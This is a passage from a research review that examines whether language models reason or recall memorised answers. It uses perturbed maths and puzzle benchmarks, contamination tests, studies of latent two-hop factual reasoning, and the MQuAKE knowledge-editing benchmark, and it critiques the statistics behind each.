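where $a$ is the number sold in April and $d$ is 2, for "half as many". A program checks that $f(48, 2) = 72$, the published answer. The language model then proposes new values that suit the story, here $a = 30$ and $d = 5$, and the program computes $f(30, 5) = 36$. Finally, the model lists the phrases that have to change, and the program makes the replacements. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", because "5 clips" would be a different problem. The procedure discards any question whose text and formula no longer seem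 to agree.

Barker and colleagues changed the numbers only in problems that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had solved in their original form. They then gave the changed versions to three models. MAWPS, the other collection in the table, contains shorter and more regular word problems.

| Model | GSM8K, 2,000 originals | GSM8K, 732 renumbered | MAWPS, 1,772 originals | MAWPS, 1,597 renumbered |
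|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31 billion weights) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The paper reports that the three models lost 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 percentage points on GSM8K. It measures these losses from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every source problem, but Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Compared with their own scores on the full set of originals, Gemma4 lost about 7 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost between 2 and 3, which could be due to chance. These comparisons aren't quite fair either, because problems that GPT-OSS can solve are probably easier than average. The MAWPS results show how much this selection matters, since all three models scored higher on the renumbered problems than on the originals.

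Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a starting point. Suppose a model always solves 80 problems out of 100 and solves each of the other 20 half the time. It will get about 90 right. If we keep those 90 and ask them again without changing a word, we should expect

$$\frac{80 + 10 \times 0.5}{90} \approx 94\%,$$

a loss of 6 points that has nothing to do with new numbers. A second run of the 732 unchanged problems would give a proper baseline.

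Some renumbered questions may also be faulty, since Barker and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks can miss subtle inconsistencies. Only 39% of the GSM8K source problems passed the checks, compared with 94% for MAWPS. They also note that some apparent errors may come from answers that were cut off or that their software could not read. I think the table shows a modest weakness on GSM8K and a negligible one on MAWPS.

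For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote the changes by hand. They took problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection drawn from American school competitions, and wrote two new versions of each. The *simple* version, usually with new numbers, can still be solved by the original method, but the *hard* version cannot. Both have new answers, and a second student checked each one. This produced 279 problems, each in three versions including the original.

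The stronger models barely noticed the simple changes. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, went from 94.3% to 95.0%, and o1-preview scored 87.8% both times. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 62.0%, but with 279 problems this is hard to tell from noise. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{279} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{279}} \approx 0.04,$$

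or 4 points, and GPT-4o lost 5. (Each altered problem has a matching original, so a paired analysis could be more precise.)

The scores of one small model, MetaMath-13B, show the effect of memorised answers. MATH has a training set and a test set. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. After the simple changes, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. If the model had learned methods from those problems, it should have kept most of that advantage, because the methods still applied. The strongest models scored about the same on both sets, but they may still have memorised answers, because both sets are public and could have been in their training data.

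### Changed conditions

The hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* lowered every model's score.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the question is how likely it is that the three were sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in a row, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a fixed order, and the question is how likely it is that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. There are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with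 the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues accept that the hard versions are more difficult than the original problems. Their instructions asked for changes that require deeper understanding and more difficult techniques. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial, and others make a number too large for brute force. The fall in o1-mini's accuracy from 94.3% to 78.5% could therefore come from reusing the old method, from the added difficulty, or both, and accuracy alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

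Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, which shows the model the old method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on the hard versions, from 38.7% to 49.5%. o1-mini stayed at 78.5% because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. They attribute the losses to misleading demonstrations. That is probably true of some, but a model that solves a problem half the time will give one right and one wrong answer in half of all pairs of runs, even without a demonstration. Without repeated runs, we can't say how many of the 24 losses came from the example.

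*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the difficulty problem by using questions that a child could answer. Its test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of written puzzles in Chinese and 57 pairs with pictures. In one original puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must say when they meet. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. This version takes less arithmetic than the original, yet the models did far worse on the changed puzzles.

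| Model | Original puzzle | Changed puzzle | Changed puzzle, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The last column addresses another objection, that the model may be correcting what looks like a typing error. A person who read that two cars were driving apart and was then asked when they would meet might well assume a mistake and answer the question the writer seemed to intend. This is sensible with ordinary users, who make typing errors more often than they set trick questions. Yan and colleagues therefore added a line to the prompt assuring the model that the problem was correct and asking it to follow the literal meaning. With this line, o1 recovered 11 of the 56 points it had lost, so correcting apparent typing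 errors seems to explain some of the loss but not most of it.

The instruction also cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* puzzles from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

The models did worst on puzzles with no solution. o1 recognised only 13.8% of the 32 unsolvable written puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. o1 also did poorly on the other 126 changed puzzles, scoring about 34%. With the literal-reading instruction and one worked example of another unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5's score on the unsolvable puzzles rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 11.3%. GPT-4.5, at least, seems to have been able to identify many of these puzzles as unsolvable, but only after the prompt raised that possibility.

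Yan and colleagues' experiment shows that the models of early 2025 often answered a familiar question instead of the one they were given, even when told to read literally. The researchers conclude that the models were reciting solutions instead of reasoning, but the scores don't quite establish this. The researchers picked original puzzles that leading models already solved well, which widens the gap between scores on the original and changed versions. A reader who skims can also miss the word "opposite" without ever having seen the puzzle before.

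The best evidence on newer models comes from pairs of everyday decisions that Li and colleagues built after the car-wash question spread online. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the right choice depended on an unstated condition, the models chose correctly 73% of the time if the condition was that some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, and 92% to 100% of the time for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 scored only 47% on the car-wash kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said to drive in an average of 46% of attempts.

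The same models also made the opposite mistake, and made it more often overall. In 12% to 39% of attempts, depending on the model, they answered as if a condition still applied after it had been removed. A model that always gave the obvious answer would not make this mistake.

In their experiment with seven open-weight models, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each preferred one answer over the other:

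$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

They varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. If a model fully understood that the car has to be there, its car-wash curve would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, both curves fell with distance in much the same shape, and the car-wash curve was simply lower by a roughly constant amount:

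$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0.$$

The condition therefore counted as only one consideration against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the seven models that preferred driving, did so because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. That preference was about +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so an average shift of −2.5 was more than enough to reverse it.

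A prompt can seem to fix this problem without doing so. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of their broader set of 500 questions that it got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on the matched pairs, the same prompt made it slightly worse at telling when the condition applied. The two sets differ in format and scoring, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model in their main analysis gave a reliable improvement, and it was small.

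Models that grade answers can make the same mistake as the models that give them. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers, which is common practice for free-text answers. Li and colleagues tested a GPT-5.4 grader on responses whose correct marks they already knew. When its instructions described the hidden condition, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions from which that condition had been removed. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 cases. This is a reason to keep the original version of an altered question out of a grader's instructions, though it doesn't show that the RoR-Bench marks are wrong.

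### Wrong answers that match the original answer

Accuracy shows how often a model fails on a changed question, and the wrong answers themselves give some idea of why. Someone who finds the changed baker problem hard might answer 2 or 11. Someone who answers 19 has very probably solved the original problem. So a useful measure is the share of wrong answers to changed questions that equal the right answer to the original:

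$$r = \frac{\text{wrong answers equal to the original answer}}{\text{all wrong answers to the changed questions}}.$$

Huang and colleagues counted these for both versions of their 279 problems.

| Model | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0 of 14 (0%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 106 (3.8%) | 14 of 169 (8.3%) |
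| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 116 (5.2%) | 13 of 171 (7.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 13 of 191 (6.8%) | 18 of 251 (7.2%) |

o1-mini got 16 of the original problems wrong and 60 of the hard versions, so the hard change cost it 44 problems. Nine of its 60 wrong answers equalled the original answer. Even if memory was responsible for all nine, that is only about a fifth of the extra errors, and the other 35 need another explanation, such as greater difficulty.

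o1-mini makes matching errors on 3.2% of all 279 problems, and Llama on 6.5%. Matching errors are still a larger share of o1-mini's errors (15.0%, against 7.2% for Llama) because o1-mini makes far fewer errors overall. The larger share therefore doesn't show that stronger models rely more on memory.

Some wrong answers will match the original answer by luck, especially where the answers are small whole numbers. If 2% of wrong answers matched by chance, o1-mini's 60 errors would include about one match, so chance is unlikely to account for all nine. Other matches will come from careless reading. Anybody who overlooks the order of the presenters will answer 1/12, whether or not they have seen the original problem. Huang and colleagues compared the full text of the matching responses and found only one case, from the small model Gemma 2, of identical responses to both versions. So the models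 usually worked through the problem afresh, using the old condition instead of the new one, rather than copying out a stored solution.

The measure also misses some errors that seem to come from memory. One original problem asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. o1-mini sometimes answered "10 and 13" when the right answer was 10. It had solved the new equation but listed every solution, as the original problem asked. The original answer was 5, so this error doesn't count as a match. A model that applies an old method to new numbers will usually give a new wrong answer, which the measure would also miss.

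To catch such cases, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, well above the 15.0% and 7.6% that matched the original answer. But with only 20 errors per model, the 95% range around o1-mini's 40% runs from roughly 20% to 60%, and a human judge has to decide what counts as memorisation. I would treat the share of matching errors as the more reliable figure, and the hand count as a reason to think that share underestimates memorisation.

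### Multiple-choice exams

Multiple-choice questions allow two further tests, because the right answer is already on the page.

One test is to delete the question and show the model only the options. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores much higher has found something useful in the options. It might have found a cue, for example if exam writers tend to make the correct option longer and more carefully qualified, or it might recognise the set of options from a published exam. We can't tell which from the score. Similarly, the high scores of classifiers that saw only the hypothesis showed a flaw in the entailment data, but didn't show that every model used it.

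The other test replaces the correct option with "none of the others". Suppose the question is which vitamin prevents scurvy, and the options are A, C, D and K. Replacing C makes "none of the others" the right answer. A model can still use the remembered fact to answer correctly, by recognising that vitamin C is missing. But if it just picks the option most strongly associated with the question, it will choose another vitamin.

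The format could cause part of any fall in accuracy. Recognising a right answer is usually easier than rejecting three wrong ones, and a model may have learned that "none of the others" is seldom correct. A fair test would therefore also include questions where the phrase replaces a *wrong* option, so that the researcher can subtract the rate at which the model wrongly chooses it. Li and colleagues use the same paired scoring.

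Many medical exam questions ask for the *best* next step. If we remove the best treatment from the list, the second-best may become a defensible choice that a doctor might also pick. A drop in accuracy on such questions shows a lack of understanding only if specialists have confirmed that every remaining option is wrong.

### Contaminated question sets

All these tests infer memorisation from mistakes. A test can sometimes show memorisation directly by asking for an answer that nobody could work out from the information given. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, did this with capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver takes apart a program to find a secret string, the *flag*. They gave models from the Claude and GPT-5 families the description of a challenge but not the program. A flag is too arbitrary to guess, so a model that produces it must have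 seen it before.

The models reproduced flags from picoCTF, a public collection for which people often publish solutions online. On a second collection, NYU-CTF, Benkraouda and colleagues found very little recall. They also had the models attempt the full challenges with names changed or descriptions reworded, and the models still solved most of the ones they had solved before. A model can evidently both remember answers and do real analysis, so a contaminated test doesn't mean that every success on it is recall. Finding no recall in one collection is also weak evidence about another.

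Models can memorise changed questions too. The car-wash question was a good test in February 2026 because models had not seen it before. Li and colleagues point out that its fame may since have raised scores on questions where the hidden condition applies. A model may now have memorised the answer "drive", which would be wrong for somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. RoR-Bench is also on the web, with the changed puzzles beside the originals, so a later model might score highly because it reads more carefully or because it has seen the answers. Renumbering programs like the one Barker and colleagues built have an advantage because they can produce new questions after a model has finished training.

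## Two-step factual questions with the remembered pairings removed

A program can vary a word problem by changing its numbers, but real facts, such as the year an actress was born, are fixed. To test whether a model can combine two real facts, researchers therefore have to find questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of such questions, SOCRATES, and had models answer them immediately, without a chain of thought.

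### Answers that skip the bridge

One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984 (the bridge entity), when Los Angeles held the Games, so the answer is the United States. A model can answer correctly without knowing the year.

With a *subject-object shortcut*, the model goes straight from Johansson to the United States. She is American, so the two names often appear together in text, and a model that names the country it associates with her will be right. The direct link between the British Prime Minister's spouse and Carrie Johnson is of the same kind. With a *relation-object shortcut*, the model uses only the part of the question that doesn't mention Johansson. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whoever the question is about.

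Emma Stone would make a better test. She is also American, but she was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Summer Olympics, so both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

In the Olympics question, the first fact leads from Johansson to 1984 and the second from 1984 to the United States. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents of the kind that models train on, and dropped every question whose starting name and final answer appeared together in any of them. Johansson's question fails this test. Stone's would probably fail too, because she stars in *Bugonia*, a remake of a South Korean film, and articles about it mention both her and South Korea. The filter therefore removes some questions that the co-occurrence would not have helped a model answer.

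It can also miss pairs. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so two names that never appear together in any of the 4.8 billion documents may still appear together in a text GPT-4o was trained on.

Counting names in documents does not detect the relation-object shortcut, so Yang and colleagues blanked out the subject of each question and asked the model again. They removed any question it still answered correctly, because it was probably guessing from the wording.

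Models also sometimes ignore the instruction to answer immediately and write something like "1984, so the United States". Yang and colleagues excluded these answers because a model that has written the intermediate step only has to recall one more fact.

### Latent composability

A wrong answer to a two-step question may just mean that the model doesn't know when Johansson was born. *Latent composability* sets such cases aside. Let $K$ be the set of questions that survive the filters and for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly. Then

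$$C = \frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ that the model answers correctly without written steps}}{\text{all questions in } K}.$$

The table gives invented results for one model on eight questions, all of which have already passed the co-occurrence filter.

| Question | Knows first fact | Knows second fact | Right with subject blanked out | Writes the bridge | Two-step answer right | In $K$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
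| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The model got four of the eight two-step questions right, an accuracy of 50%. Only questions 1 to 4 belong in $K$, and it got one of those right, so its latent composability is 1/4, or 25%. Restricting the measure to $K$ excludes answers like the one to question 8, which the model got right without knowing the first fact and so can't have reached by combining the two.

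Press and colleagues had earlier measured the share of questions a model fails even though it knows both facts, which they called the *compositionality gap*. Latent composability is one minus that gap, calculated after the filters are applied.

Because $K$ depends on what each model knows, two models with the same score may have earned it on different questions.

### Results for the models of 2024

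Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES. GPT-4o's latent composability, measured without written steps, was 7.6%. Its composability rose to 92.8% when it could write out the steps, so it had the facts and could usually combine them in writing.

The best models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country but about 6% when it was a year. An overall figure like 7.6% therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the set contains. One possible reason for the difference is that models get more practice recalling facts about countries than about years. Text about France gives its capital, president and currency, while text that mentions 1984 mostly uses it to date something else. A country is also easier to guess from a person's name than a birth year is, although the model must still use the guessed country to answer the question.

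Scores were about three times higher on unfiltered questions. Yang and colleagues also found that 85% of an earlier dataset was open to the subject-object shortcut. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey research on multi-step reasoning in *Opening the Black Box* and take the threefold difference as a sign that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory.

That conclusion may be too strong, because some of the drop could come from the obscurity of the facts and not from the loss of a shortcut. People and places that never appear beside the answer in 4.8 billion documents tend to be obscure, and a model may know an obscure fact well enough to state it but not well enough to use it in a two-step question. Matching the filtered and unfiltered questions for how often each single fact appears in the text would help separate the two causes.

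Even so, unfiltered scores can greatly overstate how well a model combines facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions from MQuAKE, the benchmark of fact chains, by whether a model knew every fact involved. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights knew both facts for 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of them correctly, or 59%. GPT-4o's 7.6% on the filtered questions doesn't mean it is worse than this small model at combining facts. The two sets contain different kinds of question, so we can't attribute the whole difference to co-occurrence. Remembered pairings may also be why an edit to one fact can leave the answers that depend on it unchanged.

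### Looking for the bridge inside the network

If a model combines two facts without writing anything down, the bridge between them should appear somewhere in its hidden states. With *Patchscopes*, an experimenter can look for it by copying a hidden state from one prompt into another, where it replaces a dummy word. The second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung before the dummy word. These descriptions prompt the model to describe whatever comes next. If it then writes about John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him.

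Yang and colleagues found the bridge in the hidden states more often for question types with high latent composability. According to Pan and colleagues' summary of the result, models tended not to build the bridge when a question was open to the shortcut. This fits the idea that the filtered scores measure real two-step reasoning.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used the same method to work out why models fail when they know both facts. They generated 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and discarded those that a model could complete without the song's title or without the word "performer". They did not check whether the names appear together in training text. On the prompts that six open models completed correctly, they found a sequence:

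1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the word "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information from there to the last word of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the hidden state at the last word comes to encode Yoko Ono.

Finding a name in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last word, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They combined this test with two ways of reading the last word's state and detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, depending on the model.

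The sequence suggests how a model could store both facts and still answer incorrectly. Information moves through the layers in only one direction. If the model doesn't identify John Lennon until a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that store his wife's name.

To test this, Biran and colleagues invented *back-patching*. They ran a prompt, copied a hidden state from a later layer, and ran the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. The table gives the results for patches at the last word of the song's title, or its equivalent in other prompts.

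| Model | Layers | Bridge first found, when the answer was right | Bridge first found, when the answer was wrong | Wrong answers that some patch repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
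| Pythia, 12 billion | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The repairs show that these models often contain what they need for the answer but fail to apply it in a single pass. The evidence that they fail because the bridge appears too late is weaker. Biran and colleagues say the bridge generally appears later when the answer is wrong, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier, and one of those two, the smaller Pythia, had the highest repair rate.

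The repair rates are also generous, because a wrong answer counted as repaired if any combination of layers fixed it. A model with 32 layers offers

$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

ways to copy a state from a later layer to an earlier one. Some of those will produce the right answer by luck, especially where only a few answers are plausible. Making equally many random changes to the same layers would show how often. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical remedy, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they expect written steps to work far better.

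Longer chains fit the step-by-step picture less well. On four-hop questions in the same MQuAKE experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject's name, at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion and argue that models recall many loosely related facts at once and then pick out the relevant one. They saw no inversion on two-hop questions, where the bridge became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. A memorised pairing would also make the answer readable before the steps leading to it. Even if a model can recall each fact in a chain, its training text may have mentioned the first subject and the final answer together.

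### Invented facts

Researchers cannot search all of a commercial model's training data, but they can teach the model facts that did not exist when it was trained. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts, with each fact reworded 30 times.

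For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the models were tested on the two-step questions.

The models mostly succeeded with written steps but scored at chance without them. The two open models did not even assign the right city a noticeably higher probability than a random city from the other answers.

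Balesni and colleagues then tested the idea that the facts were in the wrong layers. If a model stores facts at random depths, the first fact of a chain should come before the second about half the time, so a model held back only by their order should get about 50% right. They also forced the right order by training only Llama 3's lower layers on the first facts and only the next layers up on the second facts. Accuracy stayed at chance. It also stayed at chance in a version that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at the right word, because the model learned to do this only for the training questions. Late resolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for invented facts.

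Llama 3 began to answer some of the two-step questions when "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but they also point out that the shared document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so the model could have learned that pairing without using Hay. If it did, the experiment demonstrates, under controlled conditions, the shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to remove, and gives a good reason for removing it.

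Their clearest evidence for real combination comes from mixing invented facts with real ones. They taught Llama 3 that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and asked in effect who created her favourite language. Llama 3 already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document anywhere had linked him to Nadia. Over 17 sets of invented facts like this one, it answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly without written steps, well above chance. It knew only about 65% of the real facts involved. If its right answers all came from those, it combined the two facts in roughly

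$$\frac{0.20}{0.65} \approx 31\%$$

of the cases where it could have done.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because a bridge has to play two roles. "Hay" is the output of the first look-up and the input to the second, and a model that has learned each fact separately may represent Hay differently in the two roles. The problem disappears when the model writes the name down, because the written word is an ordinary input. They do not explain why models succeed with Scala, a real bridge. Training on thousands of sentences that mention Scala, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the topic, may have brought its two representations together. Hay, an invented bridge, appeared only in a few dozen rewordings of two facts.

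Training on more combined questions might also have helped. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small networks first memorised the answers to two-step questions, then much later and quite suddenly began to combine facts they had not seen combined. The change came sooner when the training data had a higher ratio of combined facts to single facts. Balesni and colleagues kept this ratio fixed and acknowledge that it may have been too low.

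### Newer models

The most informative test of later models comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) uses questions in which one fact supplies a number needed to find another fact, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as *filler*, which contains no information about the answer but gives the model more tokens to process before it replies.

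| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-step questions and 3.9% on three-step ones. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. These scores are plain accuracies rather than latent composability, so missing knowledge could lower them, but it probably matters little for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing.

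Greenblatt tried to make shortcuts useless by joining unrelated facts, instead of counting co-occurrences as Yang and colleagues did. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, which is 37. The answer is Roger Martin du Gard, who has probably almost never been mentioned in connection with rubidium. Some pairs probably do share a document, such as a long list of scientific facts that names both Tesla and radon, but that would give a model little reason to connect them. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one scores under 5%. This method rules out remembered pairings less reliably than a search of the training text would, but a score of 60% is hard to explain by the few that might remain.

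Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini figures, because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply to push it into answering directly, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the score at a little under 10%. Raising the limit on reply length should have improved the results if the model was still reasoning, but it barely changed them.

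Familiarity with the facts also affected the scores, as it may have in SOCRATES. On a subset of questions that Greenblatt judged to use better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

The late-resolution account does not easily explain why filler helps, because extra tokens do not add layers. If the model computes the first answer at layer 40, no token can use it before layer 41, however many tokens there are. Filler may give the model more positions at which to attempt the first look-up, so that one of them finishes early enough. But the gain suggests that running out of layers is not the only difficulty.

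Greenblatt also compared chained questions with sums of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. They could recall two facts and add them, but struggled to use the result to look up something else, which is the step a bridge entity requires.

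Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 could then answer some two-step questions about invented people, even with ten unrelated chains of facts mixed in. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 complete tables of the facts for each step. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model solved every two-step and three-step chain and over 75% of the four-step ones.

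Smaller models with less training can fail even here. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each person with someone else born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text was added to the prompt. Remembered facts can't have helped or hurt, since everything the models needed was in seven short sentences of the prompt.

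## MQuAKE: testing whether an edited fact changes the answers that depend on it

Language models are unreliable at combining two facts, even when neither has been edited. Editing makes this harder because the model has to combine an edited fact with facts it learned in training. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to measure how often edited models succeed. Each item consists of one or more edits and a multi-hop question whose correct answer changes as a result.

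### How Zhong and colleagues built the questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples. Zhong and colleagues kept 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They drew chains of two, three or four facts, with no loops and no relation used twice. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and they dropped any chain with a fact that it could not recall on its own. For each chain, ChatGPT wrote three wordings of a question that names the first entity but none of the bridges.

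The larger part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 items with *counterfactual* edits, which install false facts. For each chain, a program picked one or more of its facts and replaced the object of each with another that fits the same relation, for example one city with another. Every set of edits had to leave a complete chain with a new final answer. Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on 3,000 of these items.

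The other part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items based on real changes, which the researchers found by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most differences were bookkeeping, such as reclassifying an encyclopedia as a "written work", so the researchers chose by hand six relations where a difference probably meant that the world had changed. One example is the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Each item has a single edit, and about three-quarters of the questions have two hops.

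### One item, from its facts to its score

One item in MQuAKE-CF starts from three true facts:

- (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton)
- (Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar)
- (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville)

The first wording of the question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Before editing, the answer is Emeryville. The item then makes two edits:

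- (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt)
- (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Glasgow → Beijing)

The new chain goes from WALL-E to James Watt, from Watt to the University of Glasgow, which employed him, and from there to Beijing. The middle link is true, and the model has to supply it from what it learned in training.

The table shows how the scoring works, with invented replies from an edited model.

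| Prompt | Required answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-E was created by | James Watt | James Watt |
| The headquarters of University of Glasgow is located in the city of | Beijing | Beijing |
| Who is the employer of James Watt? | University of Glasgow | University of Glasgow |
| Multi-hop question, first wording | Beijing | Emeryville |
| Multi-hop question, second wording | Beijing | Emeryville |
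| Multi-hop question, third wording | Beijing | London |

*Edit-wise success* is the share of edited facts that the model recalls, here two out of two. *Instance-wise accuracy* gives the item one point if the model recalls every fact in the new chain, including unedited ones, and this model gets the point. *Multi-hop accuracy* gives the item one point if the model answers at least one of the three wordings correctly, and this model scores zero.

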